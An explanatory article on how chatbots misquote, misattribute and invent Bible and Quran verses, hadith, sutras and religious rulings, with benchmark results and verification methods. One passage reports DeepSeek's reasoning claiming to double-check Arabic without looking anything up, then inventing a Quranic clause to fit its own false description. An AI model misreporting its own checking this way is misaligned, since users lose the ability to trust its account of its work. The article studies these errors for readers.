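# How chatbots invent scripture and religious rulings, and what reduces the harm

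## What counts as scripture, and what people ask chatbots about it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions about religion much as they answer questions about cooking or tax. They often quote a holy book, cite a saying of a prophet or the Buddha, or state what religious law requires. Some of the quotations contain wrong words, and some of the sayings and rulings do not exist. Computer scientists call this hallucination, meaning fluent text that is false or unsupported.

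Chatbots hallucinate in every subject, but a false source matters especially in religion because religious communities treat certain words as binding based on where they come from. A sentence counts as scripture only if it belongs to a canon, the body of texts that a community accepts as authoritative, no matter how wise it is. A religious quotation with a false source is therefore wrong even when nobody would object to what it says.

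### What people ask

ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion every week, according to OpenAI's count for September 2025 to September 2026. Islam accounted for 45% of them, Christianity for 34%, Hinduism for 4%, Judaism for 2% and Buddhism for 1%, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly; most are about Islam* (2026). Requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and those about Christianity around Easter.

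About 22 million of the weekly requests were about studying religious texts. Another 16 million were about practices and holidays, and a similar number were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity dealt with Bible passages, compared with 13% that dealt with worship, sermons or church practices. Requests about texts are the most likely to get a quotation in reply. Even if only one in a thousand of those 22 million answers contained an altered verse (a hypothetical rate), users would receive 22,000 altered verses a week.

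The five religions named in OpenAI's count make up 86% of the total, which leaves about 10 million requests a week for every other faith and for religion in general. In *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asks how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism and Witchcraft. The question is fair because a message about the winter solstice might be about religion, folklore or astronomy. The shares also don't show the religion of the people asking. Some of them may be trying to learn about a faith other than their own, as Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out. The figures cover only one company's product, and they measure demand rather than how many answers were right.

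OpenAI wrote alongside the numbers that "AI is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth". It said that role belongs to individuals, religious leaders and congregations, and that people use AI to deepen their understanding of their faith rather than to replace it. Religious leaders may not be ready for that role. The Christian Post also cites research by the Barna Group, a firm that surveys American Christians, in which nearly half of practising Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth, but only about 12% of pastors felt prepared to advise them on using it.

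The principle is also harder to keep than it sounds. When someone asks for a verse on forgiveness and gets back a sentence in quotation marks with a chapter and verse number, the answer settles for that person what scripture contains, even if nobody gave the chatbot the authority to decide that.

### How a language model produces text

The software behind a chatbot is a language model. Given any stretch of text, it computes how likely each possible next piece is. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. To produce an answer, the software selects one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the same computation on the slightly longer text, over and over until the answer ends. The probability of a whole passage of n tokens is the product of all these steps:

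P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where P(w₂ | w₁) means the probability of the second token given the first.

The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text. At each point, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the text slightly more probable. The trained model contains only these numbers, with no separate store of documents. A text that occurred thousands of times in the training data can shape the numbers so strongly that the model reproduces it word for word, which researchers call verbatim recall. The opening of Psalm 23 in the King James Version is probably one such text. After "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not", nearly all the probability should fall on "want".

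For a seldom-quoted verse from the Book of Numbers, several continuations may be about equally likely, and the software selects one anyway. It produces references the same way. After the words "The Prophet said", the likely continuation is something in the style of a prophetic saying, then the name of a well-known collection and a number, whether or not that collection contains any such report under that number. Nothing in this procedure compares the output with a book.

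Exact quotation is especially hard because every word has to be right. If a model gets each word right 99% of the time, and we assume for simplicity that its errors are independent, it would reproduce a 20-word verse perfectly about 82% of the time. For the longest verse of the Quran, 2:282, which has about 130 words in Arabic, the figure is about 27%. At 99.9% accuracy per word, it rises to 88%. These calculations show how a model that gets nearly every word right can still misquote a long verse. They are not estimates for any actual model, because real errors are not independent and models quote famous passages much more accurately than obscure ones. Researchers have measured how often models misquote the Quran and the Bible.

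In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) treats hallucination as a form of misinformation and traces it to this same mechanism, predicting the next likely word. Human misinformation usually involves a lie, a bias or a sincere mistake, but a hallucinated sentence has no belief or intention behind it, so readers cannot look for the usual signs of a dishonest or careless speaker.

Shao also distinguishes between cases where reliable human knowledge does not exist and cases where it exists but never reached the model. Religious texts mostly raise the second problem. For example, a Buddhist discourse may be in print in a Kyoto library but almost absent from the training data. Models do better where knowledge is settled and widely published. Shao cites a study in which only 0.6% of the academic references that ChatGPT gave on topics of broad scientific consensus were hallucinated, but calls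 this evidence episodic. It also concerns whether a reference exists, which is an easier standard than getting each word of a verse right.

Many chatbots can now search the web or another collection before answering, which gives the model an actual text to copy from. This helps, but how much depends on what the search finds. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, presented as fact an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers. The source was real, but the software had no way to detect that it was a joke.

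### How people check religious authority by hand

Religious communities had methods for catching false quotations long before computers. These methods differ a great deal, and so does the work needed to show that a passage is not genuine.

The Quran is the simplest case. It has 114 chapters and, in the most common numbering, 6,236 verses, so a reference such as 2:255 points to one verse. Anyone who reads Arabic can check a quotation against a copy, and many Muslims know the whole text by heart. Because the text is fixed, searching all of it can also prove that a supposed verse is absent. Quotations have to be checked against the Arabic, since Muslims generally regard translations as renderings of the meaning, and two good English versions will differ.

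Finding the right verse can still be difficult. In *Islamic Large Language Models*, a survey of research on AI and Islamic knowledge, Mouhoub (2026) notes that Quranic Arabic differs from modern Arabic in vocabulary, word forms, spelling and rhetoric. A question in modern wording may share almost no words with the verse that answers it, and a verse that does share its words may be about something else.

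The Bible has numbered verses too, but readers have to specify which Bible they mean. Protestant Bibles contain 66 books and Catholic ones 73. Psalm 23 in most English Bibles is Psalm 22 in the old Greek and Latin numbering. Many modern translations move Acts 8:37 to a footnote because the oldest manuscripts lack it, while the King James Version prints it in the main text. A quotation that looks wrong can therefore be accurate in another translation, so to check it fairly, readers first need to identify the translation.

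Hadith are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did. Each consists of a text and an isnad, the chain of people who passed it on, and scholars examine both. The ninth-century scholar al-Bukhari opens his collection with the report that the worth of actions depends on intentions. He heard it from al-Humaydi, who heard it from Sufyan, and the chain runs back through three more men to Umar ibn al-Khattab, who heard it from the Prophet. Hadith critics ask whether each person in the chain could have met the next and had a good memory and an honest reputation, and whether other chains carry the same report. They then grade the report, commonly as sound, good, weak or forged.

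A hadith can be old, famous and accurately quoted, and still be poor evidence of what the Prophet said. Mouhoub concludes that the source details and grade are part of the answer to a question about hadith. A chatbot may mislead users by giving a genuine text without its grade, but inventing a plausible text is worse, because users may treat it as evidence of what the Prophet taught.

Buddhism has several canons rather than a single closed book. The Theravada tradition of Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia preserves a canon in Pali, East Asian Buddhists use a much larger one in Chinese, and Tibetans have their own. The standard modern edition of the Chinese canon runs to 100 volumes, and large parts of it have no English translation. A sutra (sutta in Pali) is a text presented as a discourse of the Buddha, and one discourse may survive in several languages at different lengths and in different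 words. Checking a quotation means finding the collection, the text and the passage, then often comparing the parallel versions. Proving that a saying attributed to the Buddha appears in none of these canons takes far more work than proving that a verse is missing from the Quran. Buddhists were already dealing with doubtful scriptures in the fourth century, when the Chinese monk Dao'an listed those he judged spurious.

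The authority of a religious ruling depends on a qualified person as well as on a text. In Islam, jurists derive rulings from the sources through a discipline called fiqh, and a fatwa is a qualified scholar's answer to a particular question. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law (madhhabs), the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which can disagree and all remain legitimate. Mouhoub gives zakat al-fitr, the charity due at the end of Ramadan, as a subject on which an answer should make clear whose view it follows. Hanafi jurists allow people to pay it in money, while the classical position of the other schools requires food. An answer that gives either view as the rule for all Muslims is wrong, even if it cites a real jurist correctly.

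Rabbis similarly answer questions of Jewish law in writing, and these answers are called responsa. They argue from the Talmud, later law codes and earlier responsa, and their rulings too may hold for one community and not another. For example, Ashkenazi Jews traditionally avoid rice at Passover, while many Sephardi Jews eat it. To check either kind of ruling, a careful reader finds out who issued it, looks it up in that person's collected answers, and reads about the questioner's circumstances. The ruling may still not fit a new case, so people usually ask their own scholar or rabbi.

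### Five ways an answer can go wrong

The errors that chatbots make with religious material fall into five kinds. The faulty answers in this table are all made up for illustration.

| Error | Made-up example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altered wording | An answer gives Psalm 23:1 in the King James Version as "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not fear." | The verse ends with "want". |
| Wrong reference | An answer places "Love is patient, love is kind" at Romans 12:9. | The words come from 1 Corinthians 13:4. |
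| Invented passage | An answer credits the Buddha with "A borrowed lamp lights only the lender's road" and cites the Pali canon. | The canon contains no such saying. |
| Invented provenance or grading | An answer calls "Seek knowledge, even as far as China" a sound hadith from al-Bukhari. | The report is well known, but al-Bukhari's collection does not include it, and many critics grade it weak or forged. |
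| Invented ruling | An answer states that the Maliki school forbids moving house during Ramadan. | The school has no such rule. |

Misquotation is changing, dropping or adding words in a passage that exists. Misattribution is giving a wrong reference, or crediting real words to the wrong speaker or school. Fabrication is presenting a passage, source or ruling as genuine when the tradition it names has no such thing. One answer can combine several of these errors. For example, a chatbot may invent a hadith and its chain of transmission, attribute it to a real collection and grade it "sound".

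If an answer changes half the words of a verse, one researcher may call it a bad misquotation and another an invented passage. Studies define these categories differently, so their error rates can be compared only after checking what each one counted. The comparison text also affects the error rate, because a researcher who checks every Bible quotation against one translation will mark correct quotations from other translations as errors.

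Some bad answers contain none of the five. Mouhoub lists over-interpretation among the main risks with the Quran. An over-interpreted answer draws more from a verse than the verse supports because it ignores tafsir, the tradition of commentary, though every word and number in it can be accurate. Inheritance questions carry a different risk. Islamic law assigns fixed fractions of an estate to particular relatives, and a model can name the right rule but identify the wrong heirs or get the arithmetic wrong.

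Mouhoub observes that a model may write elegant Arabic while hallucinating citations or confusing schools of law, and that a smaller model with access to sources and a way to verify citations may do better on narrow religious tasks than a larger one without them. The five errors are not equally easy for an ordinary reader to catch. A reader with a Bible at hand can find a wrong Bible reference in a minute. Exposing the invented saying of the Buddha means searching three canons, and most people who receive it will not know where to start.

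## Misquoting the Quran and the Bible

Chatbots misquote the Quran and the Bible, even though these should be the easiest scriptures for them to quote. Many websites carry both books, and *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on machine translation for 1,600 languages, says models were probably trained on the entire Bible. Measured error rates run from zero to more than 99%, and much of that variation comes from which models people tested, which verses they asked for and what they counted as an error.

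### Why models misquote books they have seen many times

In December 2024, Ben Kaiser asked 11 language models for passages from the Bible and published the incorrect answers, which show several causes of misquotation.

A chatbot never goes back to change a word it has written, so one mistake can spoil the rest of a verse. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash quoted 2 Chronicles 11:14 in the King James Version correctly up to "came to Judah and Jerusalem: for". The verse goes on to explain that Jeroboam and his sons had barred the Levites from the priesthood. The model instead ended it with "their bread was not found", which sounds like the King James Version but isn't in the verse.

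Models recall text better when it is repeated in their training data, and some verses of a book appear far more often than others. People print John 3:16 on posters and preach on it, but few ever quote Obadiah 16. Kaiser asked 11 models for both verses in the New International Version (NIV), wording the requests the same way. Ten models got John 3:16 right, and only three got Obadiah 16 right. Two verses can't establish a rule, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from how models are trained. *QUILL* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models supply quotations for a piece of writing, reports that models also tend to repeat well-known lines outside scripture, and that they often invent quotations or credit them to the wrong person.

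Another problem with quoting the Bible in English is that the training data contain many translations of the same verse. The one model that missed John 3:16, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, wrote that God gave "his one and only begotten Son". The NIV has "one and only Son" and the King James Version has "only begotten Son". The next word after "only" differs between the two translations, and the model's answer combined them. Several of the wrong answers for Obadiah 16 look like similar mixtures. The NIV has "holy hill", but two models wrote "holy mountain", as in the King James Version and the English Standard Version.

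Scriptures also repeat themselves, sometimes with small changes. *MiqraBERT* (2026), a paper on finding parallel passages in Biblical Hebrew by computer, lists pairs such as Exodus 20:2 and Deuteronomy 5:6, which have the same Hebrew words. A model that confuses these two verses is unlikely to get the wording wrong, but it can easily give the wrong reference. In other pairs the differences matter a great deal. In 2 Samuel 24:1 the anger of the LORD moves David to count the people of Israel, but in 1 Chronicles 21:1 Satan does. Looser overlaps are common too. According to *Omnilingual MT*, about 30% of the verses in the Gospel of John are close in meaning to verses in other books.

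Similar phrases can even recur within one passage. In the King James Version, Lamentations 3:21 has "therefore have I hope", and verse 24 has "therefore will I hope in him". Gemini 1.5 Flash began with the first phrase, ended with words from the second, and left out "to my mind" from verse 21. The Quran has many such near-repetitions. For example, the question of who does greater wrong than someone who invents a lie about God appears in several places. It begins with *fa-man* ("so who") in 6:144 and 18:15, but with *wa-man* ("and who") in 6:21.

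Arabic script makes exact quotation harder still. Everyday Arabic leaves out most short vowels, but printed Qurans mark them with diacritics, small signs above and below the letters. Changing a vowel sign can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Verse 9:3 declares that God is free of obligation to the polytheists, and so is His Messenger (*rasuluhu*). If the word is misread as *rasulihi*, God disowns the Messenger too. The Quran also circulates online in both a traditional and a modern spelling. The word for resurrection, *qiyama*, has a full letter alif in the modern spelling and often a small raised one in the traditional spelling. Readers pronounce both the same way, but the characters differ, so a simple computer comparison finds a mismatch.

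### How to score a quotation

The simplest score is exact match, the percentage of verses for which a model's answer is identical to the reference text.

Word-level edit distance, *d*, measures how far a wrong answer is from the reference text by counting the fewest word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the answer into the reference. If the reference has *n* words, the similarity score is 1 − *d*/*n*, where 1 means a perfect quotation.

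Suppose a chatbot gives Psalm 23:1 in the King James Version as "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall lack nothing". The real verse ends "I shall not want". Two substitutions repair the answer, "not" for "lack" and "want" for "nothing", and no single change would do it. The verse has nine words, so:

d = 2, n = 9, similarity = 1 − 2/9 ≈ 0.78

The World English Bible, a free modern translation, ends the verse with "I shall lack nothing", so the chatbot's ending would be correct if it named that translation. The NIV has "I lack nothing". Compared with the NIV, the chatbot's answer has one extra word in an eight-word verse, and its similarity is about 0.88. Whether the answer is a misquotation therefore depends on the translation it names. If neither the user nor the chatbot has named one, a fair checker has to accept the wording of any published translation. "One and only begotten Son" would still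 fail, because it matches neither of the translations it comes from.

Both scores can mislead. Edit distance doesn't measure meaning, so "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall want" scores 0.89, better than "I shall lack nothing", although it means the opposite of the psalm. Exact match gives zero both to an answer with one slip and to an answer with nothing right. When Kaiser asked for the whole of Romans 6 in the King James Version, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced a text nine word edits away from the original. The chapter has about 480 words, so the similarity is 0.98, but the answer still failed exact match. The same model also failed when asked for Obadiah 16, writing that the people of Tahpanhes, an Egyptian city that the Book of Obadiah never mentions, would be destroyed.

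Test designers must decide how to handle Arabic spelling and vowels before comparing texts. Removing the diacritics and merging variant letter forms, which researchers call normalisation, stops valid spellings from counting as errors, but it also makes the two readings of 9:3 identical.

### Tests on the Quran

The widest gap between models comes from a benchmark at the International Islamic University Malaysia (IIUM). *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content* (Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues, 2026; presented in November 2025) tested how often a range of models generated Quranic verses that exactly matched the original. Most of the small open-source models, which people can run on their own computers, reproduced fewer than 1% of the verses exactly. The best commercial model reproduced up to 69%.

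These figures exaggerate the differences in accuracy per word because they count only exact matches. A Quranic verse averages about 12 words. If errors were independent, a model that got 97% of words right would reproduce a 12-word verse perfectly 69% of the time, while one that got two-thirds right would do so less than 1% of the time. So the small models may have learned a good part of the text. Still, a verse with every third word wrong is not the Quran, so it is little help to a Muslim who wants the verse.

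The figures could also change a lot depending on how diacritics are scored. Alghifari and colleagues list incorrect diacritical marks as one form of hallucination in Quranic text. A fully vowelled verse contains dozens of marks, so if each one has to be right, a model can get every letter right and still fail. The small models did much better when they had a tool for looking verses up in a database and didn't have to rely on recall. Their accuracy then exceeded 95%, which suggests that they could copy a verse well enough once they had it.

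In early 2025 Hussam Hallak of Old Dominion University, in Virginia, asked three chatbots for Quranic verses in Arabic and checked the answers against the real text. *Large Language Models (LLMs) are hallucinating in Arabic about the Quran* (2025), which Hallak wrote for the university's web science and digital libraries group (WS-DL), takes its first questions from a 2023 experiment by Ali-Reza Bhojani and Marcus Schwarting. They had asked ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard what the Quran says about misinformation, and only two of the 20 answers they collected were free of mistakes. Bhojani and Schwarting also counted accurate but irrelevant verses as mistakes, so the other 18 answers did not necessarily all contain misquotations. But some of the errors were misquotations. In verse 17:81, "the truth has come", the chatbots swapped the subject and the verb.

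When Hallak asked newer chatbots the same questions, all the quotations were correct. The errors came back when Hallak reworded the request or asked for more verses.

When asked for verses about falsehood, Google's Gemini quoted 17:81 correctly, then gave a passage it labelled 2:116. The passage was ungrammatical Arabic about a person who sells himself to wrongdoing, and it appears nowhere in the Quran. The real 2:116 rejects the claim that God has offspring. When asked for more, Gemini gave a passage labelled 4:25, which required four witnesses against men who commit adultery and confinement at home until God accepted their repentance. Hallak also classed this as text that doesn't exist in the Quran, but much of it follows 4:15–16. The real passage prescribes four witnesses and confinement for women, until they die or God gives them another way out. Whether Gemini invented a verse or badly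 misquoted one is a matter of definition, but it changed what the text prescribes and whom it applies to.

ChatGPT-4o made smaller mistakes, which WS-DL considers more dangerous because they are harder to notice. In one answer it quoted 63:4 but cited it as 58:14–15, then gave the correct reference in its next answer. In another it wrote *yasma'una* ("they listen") instead of *samma'una* ("listeners"), in a phrase from 5:42 that it labelled 5:41. Hallak caught this mistake from memory. In a third it dropped a single letter, the *fa*, from the question about inventing lies in 18:15. The sentence is still good Arabic and means almost the same thing, and Hallak noticed the omission only after comparing every word with a printed text.

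The chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek prints its reasoning before its answers, which shows how it made one of its errors. In its reasoning, it listed verses that might be relevant, including 60:12 "on not hiding testimony". The real 60:12 is about the pledge that believing women gave to the Prophet and does not mention testimony. In its answer, the chatbot quoted the opening of the verse, then added three dots and an Arabic clause in which the women promise not to conceal testimony. WS-DL confirms that this clause is nowhere in the Quran. The chatbot first described the verse falsely, then produced wording to fit that description. Its reasoning also included a line about double-checking the Arabic, but there is no sign that it looked anything up.

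Most of the quotations in the tests were accurate, so the tests don't support Hallak's broad conclusion that language models are not capable of quoting the Quran correctly in Arabic. They do prove that three widely used chatbots could misquote the Quran in early 2025, but a handful of conversations can't show how often. Schwarting himself, in AI and Faith's *Thoughts for Christians Building LLM Standards and Benchmarks*, warns against the "one-shot fallacy". The same prompt can produce many different answers, so one answer reveals little about how a model usually performs.

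The best newer models are much better at matching verses to their numbers. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models between December 2025 and March 2026. In 1,066 of its questions, the model received a chapter and verse number and had to pick the right answer from four options. The options included the most similar verse anywhere in the Quran, a verse from two places away, and a statement that no such verse exists, which was correct when the number went past the end of the chapter. Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.1% and GPT-5 scored 98.9%. GPT-4o, the model behind the ChatGPT errors above, scored 72.5%, and GPT-3.5 scored 26.6%, barely better than guessing. Some newer models also did badly, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which scored 44.6%.

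The best models have therefore probably become less likely to attach a real verse to the wrong number. But Abdelaal and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions test recognition rather than generation. They also removed the diacritics and merged variant letters before writing the questions. A model could score 99% on this test and still drop a *fa* or change a vowel when writing out a verse.

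### Tests on the Bible

Kaiser's test is small, but anyone can inspect it. He gave the models six prompts and asked for exact text in five of them:

| Request | Translation | Correct answers, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Obadiah 16 | NIV | 3 |
| John 3:16 | NIV | 10 |
| The verse after 2 Chronicles 11:13 | King James | 7 |
| Lamentations 3:19–24 | King James | 8 |
| All of Romans 6 | King James | 10 |
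| The reference for a verse about the earth being filled with knowledge of God's glory | None | 11 |

The large models Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got everything right. Their verbatim recall of Romans 6 is striking, because a model has to get each word right about 99.9% of the time to have even a 50% chance of reproducing 480 words without a mistake. The smaller models did worse, and Llama 3.1 8B failed four of the five quotations. Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024), a summary of Kaiser's write-up, adds that he set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Public chatbots usually allow some randomness, so their users may see a few more errors than Kaiser did.

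A much more pessimistic estimate comes from YouVersion, the maker of a Bible app that reports more than a billion downloads. According to Christian Today's *AI still too inaccurate when it comes to Scripture, says YouVersion founder*, its founder, Bobby Gruenewald, said in early 2026 that even the best model, working with the most popular and most indexed translations, "misquotes Scripture at least 15% of the time". For some models he put the rate as high as 60%. Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026) reported the figures on 29 March.

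Christian Today doesn't name the models tested, give the number of verses or explain how errors were scored. The coverage of the claim points to no published method, and YouVersion doesn't appear to have released one. Gruenewald has made clear that punctuation counts. Some of the errors may be commas or small shifts in wording, which he argues matter because "every word and punctuation is meaningful" in a translation. This is a reasonable standard for a Bible publisher, but most people who hear that chatbots misquote the Bible 15% of the time will imagine wrong words.

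### Why the results are so far apart

Kaiser's overall error rate is well inside Gruenewald's range of 15% to 60%. The 11 models Kaiser tested gave 55 answers to the five prompts that asked for text, and 17 of them (31%) were wrong. The two sources disagree about the best models, for which Kaiser found no errors and Gruenewald reports at least 15%. Five passages are too few to settle this, because a model that misquoted 15% of passages would still get five random ones right 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). Kaiser's passages also weren't random, since John 3:16, Romans 6 and the verses from Lamentations are all well known.

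The scoring rule could account for much of the rest. Every wrong answer that Kaiser published has at least one wrong word, so no model failed over punctuation alone. If a model got every word of a verse right but had a 5% chance of getting each of three punctuation marks wrong, about 14% of its verses would contain an error (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14), almost as many as Gruenewald reports for the best model. These numbers are invented and show only that punctuation errors could produce a rate of that size. Sanger's experience as a user fits this explanation. In *How to set up your LLM as a Bible study tutor*, he calls models "stunningly accurate" at quoting the Bible, and the worst mistakes he mentions are one missing clause and wrong punctuation at the end of a verse, which a strict rule would count as a misquotation.

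The choice of verses matters just as much. Most of the King James Version's 31,102 verses are, like Obadiah 16, quoted far less often than John 3:16. A benchmark that samples the whole Bible evenly will mostly test obscure verses, while people who ask for a verse about comfort or forgiveness will mostly get famous ones. Such a benchmark will probably show a higher error rate than ordinary users encounter, though a preacher working through the minor prophets may encounter one just as high.

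The type of request also matters. Kaiser mostly named the passage he wanted, whereas Hallak asked for verses on a theme, so the chatbots had to choose the verse, the reference and the wording. Most of the resulting errors appeared after a request for more verses. The chatbots probably give the best-known verses first, so each further request leads to text they reproduce less accurately.

The error rate also depends on the model. In the IIUM benchmark, the gap between small open models and the best commercial one was probably larger than any effect of scoring. Kaiser found the same pattern among OpenAI's models, where GPT-4o made no errors and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed two of the five quotations. An error rate for "AI" in general therefore means little, because someone who runs a small model on a laptop faces a very different risk from someone who pays for the best one.

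The figures are also getting old. Kaiser's date from December 2024, Hallak's from early 2025 and IIUM's from no later than November 2025, and Gruenewald named no models. More recent tests of the Bible have not measured quotation. *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, October 2026) evaluated 46 models and reported that AI scores very highly on multiple-choice questions about the Bible, better than humans. As with IslamicMMLU, the models only had to recognise the right answer, which is easier than writing out a verse. Today's best models very likely quote better than those of 2024, but how much better is unclear.

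Gruenewald was still making the complaint in November 2026, in Christianity Today's interview *YouVersion’s Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026). A German account of the interview, *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), reports his view that current systems don't always quote even familiar passages correctly, but gives no new error rate. He fears that small errors could build up over years and distort carefully translated texts for a generation or more. YouVersion has held back from offering an open-ended Bible chatbot, though it uses AI to search for verses.

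The company is now working with developers and AI companies on benchmarks for the accuracy of Bible quotations. Gruenewald has also said that YouVersion would help AI companies get access to reliable texts if their models could quote the Bible consistently. A benchmark that listed its verses, translations and punctuation rules would let outsiders check the 15% figure. Schwarting advises religious organisations not to keep their benchmarks internal, arguing that nobody can trust an audit without outside participants.

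## Inventing hadith, sutras and their sources

Chatbots can invent a whole hadith or Buddhist sutra and cite a source for it. These are harder to disprove than a false Quranic verse because there is no single book to search. Hadith and sutras also follow set forms, which a model can imitate without a real text to copy.

### How the parts of a false hadith fit together

A full hadith citation gives the text, the chain of narrators, the collection, the number and the grade. In hadith number 109 of *Sahih al-Bukhari*, for example, the Prophet warns that anyone who credits him with words he did not say will have a seat in hell. The compiler, al-Bukhari, heard this from Makki ibn Ibrahim, who heard it from Yazid ibn Abi Ubayd, who heard it from the Prophet's companion Salama ibn al-Akwa. Critics rate Makki and Yazid as reliable and grade the report as sound.

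A model's training data contain thousands of examples of each part of a citation, so every part of an invented citation can look right even though no book contains the combination.

A hadith's number does little to help readers spot a false citation. A reference to Quran 2:300 is obviously false because chapter 2 has only 286 verses. But the usual numbering of al-Bukhari's collection runs past 7,500, including many repeats, so almost any number a model writes belongs to some real hadith. If a saying appears three times in the collection, a model that names the right collection but picks the number at random will be right about once in 2,500 tries (3/7,500). A reader who looks up a wrong number learns only that the number is wrong. The saying could still be elsewhere in the book, in slightly different words, or in another collection.

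A hadith found in an old book may still be forged, because scholars also compiled collections of forged hadith. The twelfth-century scholar Ibn al-Jawzi compiled a large one as a warning. A chatbot can quote a report from such a book accurately and mislead the user only about its grade (how authentic scholars judge it to be).

One of the best-known forgeries shows how little has to be false. According to a story that hadith scholars often retell, Ghiyath ibn Ibrahim visited the eighth-century caliph al-Mahdi, who kept pigeons. A genuine hadith allows prizes only for archery and for races between camels or horses. Ghiyath recited it with the words "or wing" at the end, so that it covered pigeons too. The caliph paid him, called him a liar after he had left, and ordered the birds killed. If a chatbot gave Ghiyath's version today with a full citation, nearly all of it would look right:

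| Part | What the citation would give | What a check would find |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Prizes are only for camels, horses, arrows "or wing" | Everything is genuine except "or wing" |
| Chain | Ahmad ibn Yunus, Ibn Abi Dhi'b, Nafi ibn Abi Nafi, Abu Hurayra | These people did transmit the hadith, without "or wing" |
| Collection | Abu Dawud | The book contains the shorter text |
| Number | 2574 | The number leads to the shorter text |
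| Grade | Good, according to al-Tirmidhi | Al-Tirmidhi graded the shorter text |

A reader who checked the narrators, the book, the number and the grade, but did not compare the wording, would accept the forgery.

A model can also invent an entire hadith, including its chain of narrators. Yılmaz (2025), in *The Problem of Hadith Fabrication with Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4o for texts with chains and wording like those of hadith, then studied how it constructed them. The model imitated both well enough to make the texts seem authentic, but it did not check whether the narrators were connected to one another or compare the text with any source. Because Yılmaz asked for imitations, the experiment shows what a model can write on request. It does not measure how often a model invents a hadith for a user who wanted a real one.

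Buddhist discourses have a form that is just as easy to fill in. Many open with "Thus have I heard", then name where the Buddha was staying and who was with him. *Sutra on the Quest Contradictory to Both Facts and Theory* was made with a computer program that filled in this form, and it puts the Buddha in a state park near Portland, Oregon. The author says openly that the text belongs to no canon, and the setting makes the joke obvious. If the setting had been Savatthi, the Indian city where many of the real discourses take place, far fewer readers would have noticed that the text was invented.

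References to Buddhist texts can also be hard to check, because editors divide the collections differently. The Samyutta Nikaya, one of the main Pali collections, has about 2,900 discourses by one count and more than 7,700 by another. A discourse number that doesn't exist in one edition may be correct in another.

### Tests on hadith and Islamic law

Telling a chatbot to use only one book does not stop it from inventing references. A group based at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia built "Bukhari GPT", a customised version of ChatGPT, and gave it files containing al-Bukhari's collection. They instructed it to use no outside sources and to say so when the collection had no answer. El Ganadi, Aftar and colleagues, in *Generative AI for Islamic Texts* (2025), report that it still invented hadith references, gave wrong numbers and sometimes answered when it should have declined. One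 cause was that the software sometimes failed to read the files properly, and the model then used what it had learned in training instead.

The group compared Bukhari GPT with three general chatbots on 50 queries. The general chatbots had the same instructions and access to the collection online. Precision is the share of a system's results that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct results that it finds.

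| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bukhari GPT | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Claude | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemini | 0.20 | 0.23 |

On these figures, even the best of the four systems was wrong in more than half of what it returned. But these errors include misquotations and wrong numbers as well as inventions, and El Ganadi and colleagues don't give a separate rate for each. At least one of their figures is also wrong. They combine precision (P) and recall (R) into an F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R). For Gemini that comes to 0.21, but they print 0.26, which is higher than both the precision and the recall it should fall between. The systems are also old, so the results are better evidence that instructions alone can fail than of how often today's chatbots invent hadith.

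*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, July 2026) tested chatbots in a way closer to ordinary use. Volunteers in Australia and the United Kingdom put the researchers' 50 questions to any chatbot they liked, and the answers came from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Dola AI. The questions were in ten sets of five, but Akbar and colleagues drew their conclusions from only the five sets with complete responses, or 25 questions. They note that even in one of those sets the British answers seem incomplete.

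On a scale of 1 to 5, the chatbots' explanations of the Quran scored about 4.4, their ethical guidance just over 4 and their pastoral advice about 3.8. Their answers on hadith scored about 3.0, those on differences between the schools of law 2.3 and those on legal reasoning 2.1. The chatbots wrote fluently, but their citations were less complete. ChatGPT, for example, scored 4.7 for fluency and 3.0 for citations. Gemini scored highest on citations, with 3.8.

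The most common problem was vagueness. Chatbots wrote "The Prophet said" without naming a source, or named al-Bukhari or Muslim, the compiler of another major collection, without giving a number. They mentioned "scholars" without naming them and merged the views of different schools. Akbar and colleagues conclude that such gaps were considerably more common than outright fabrication. They rate missing hadith citations as "common" and possible invented citations as "rare", but give no counts.

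One of the reproduced chatbot answers attributes the saying "Allah is Kind and loves kindness in all matters" to al-Bukhari and Muslim, but gives no hadith number, chain of transmission or grade. The saying is genuine. It is number 6927 in al-Bukhari, where the Prophet says it to his wife Aisha after she answers an insult to him with a curse. But a chatbot could present an invented saying in the same way, and someone who didn't already know the hadith couldn't tell which was genuine.

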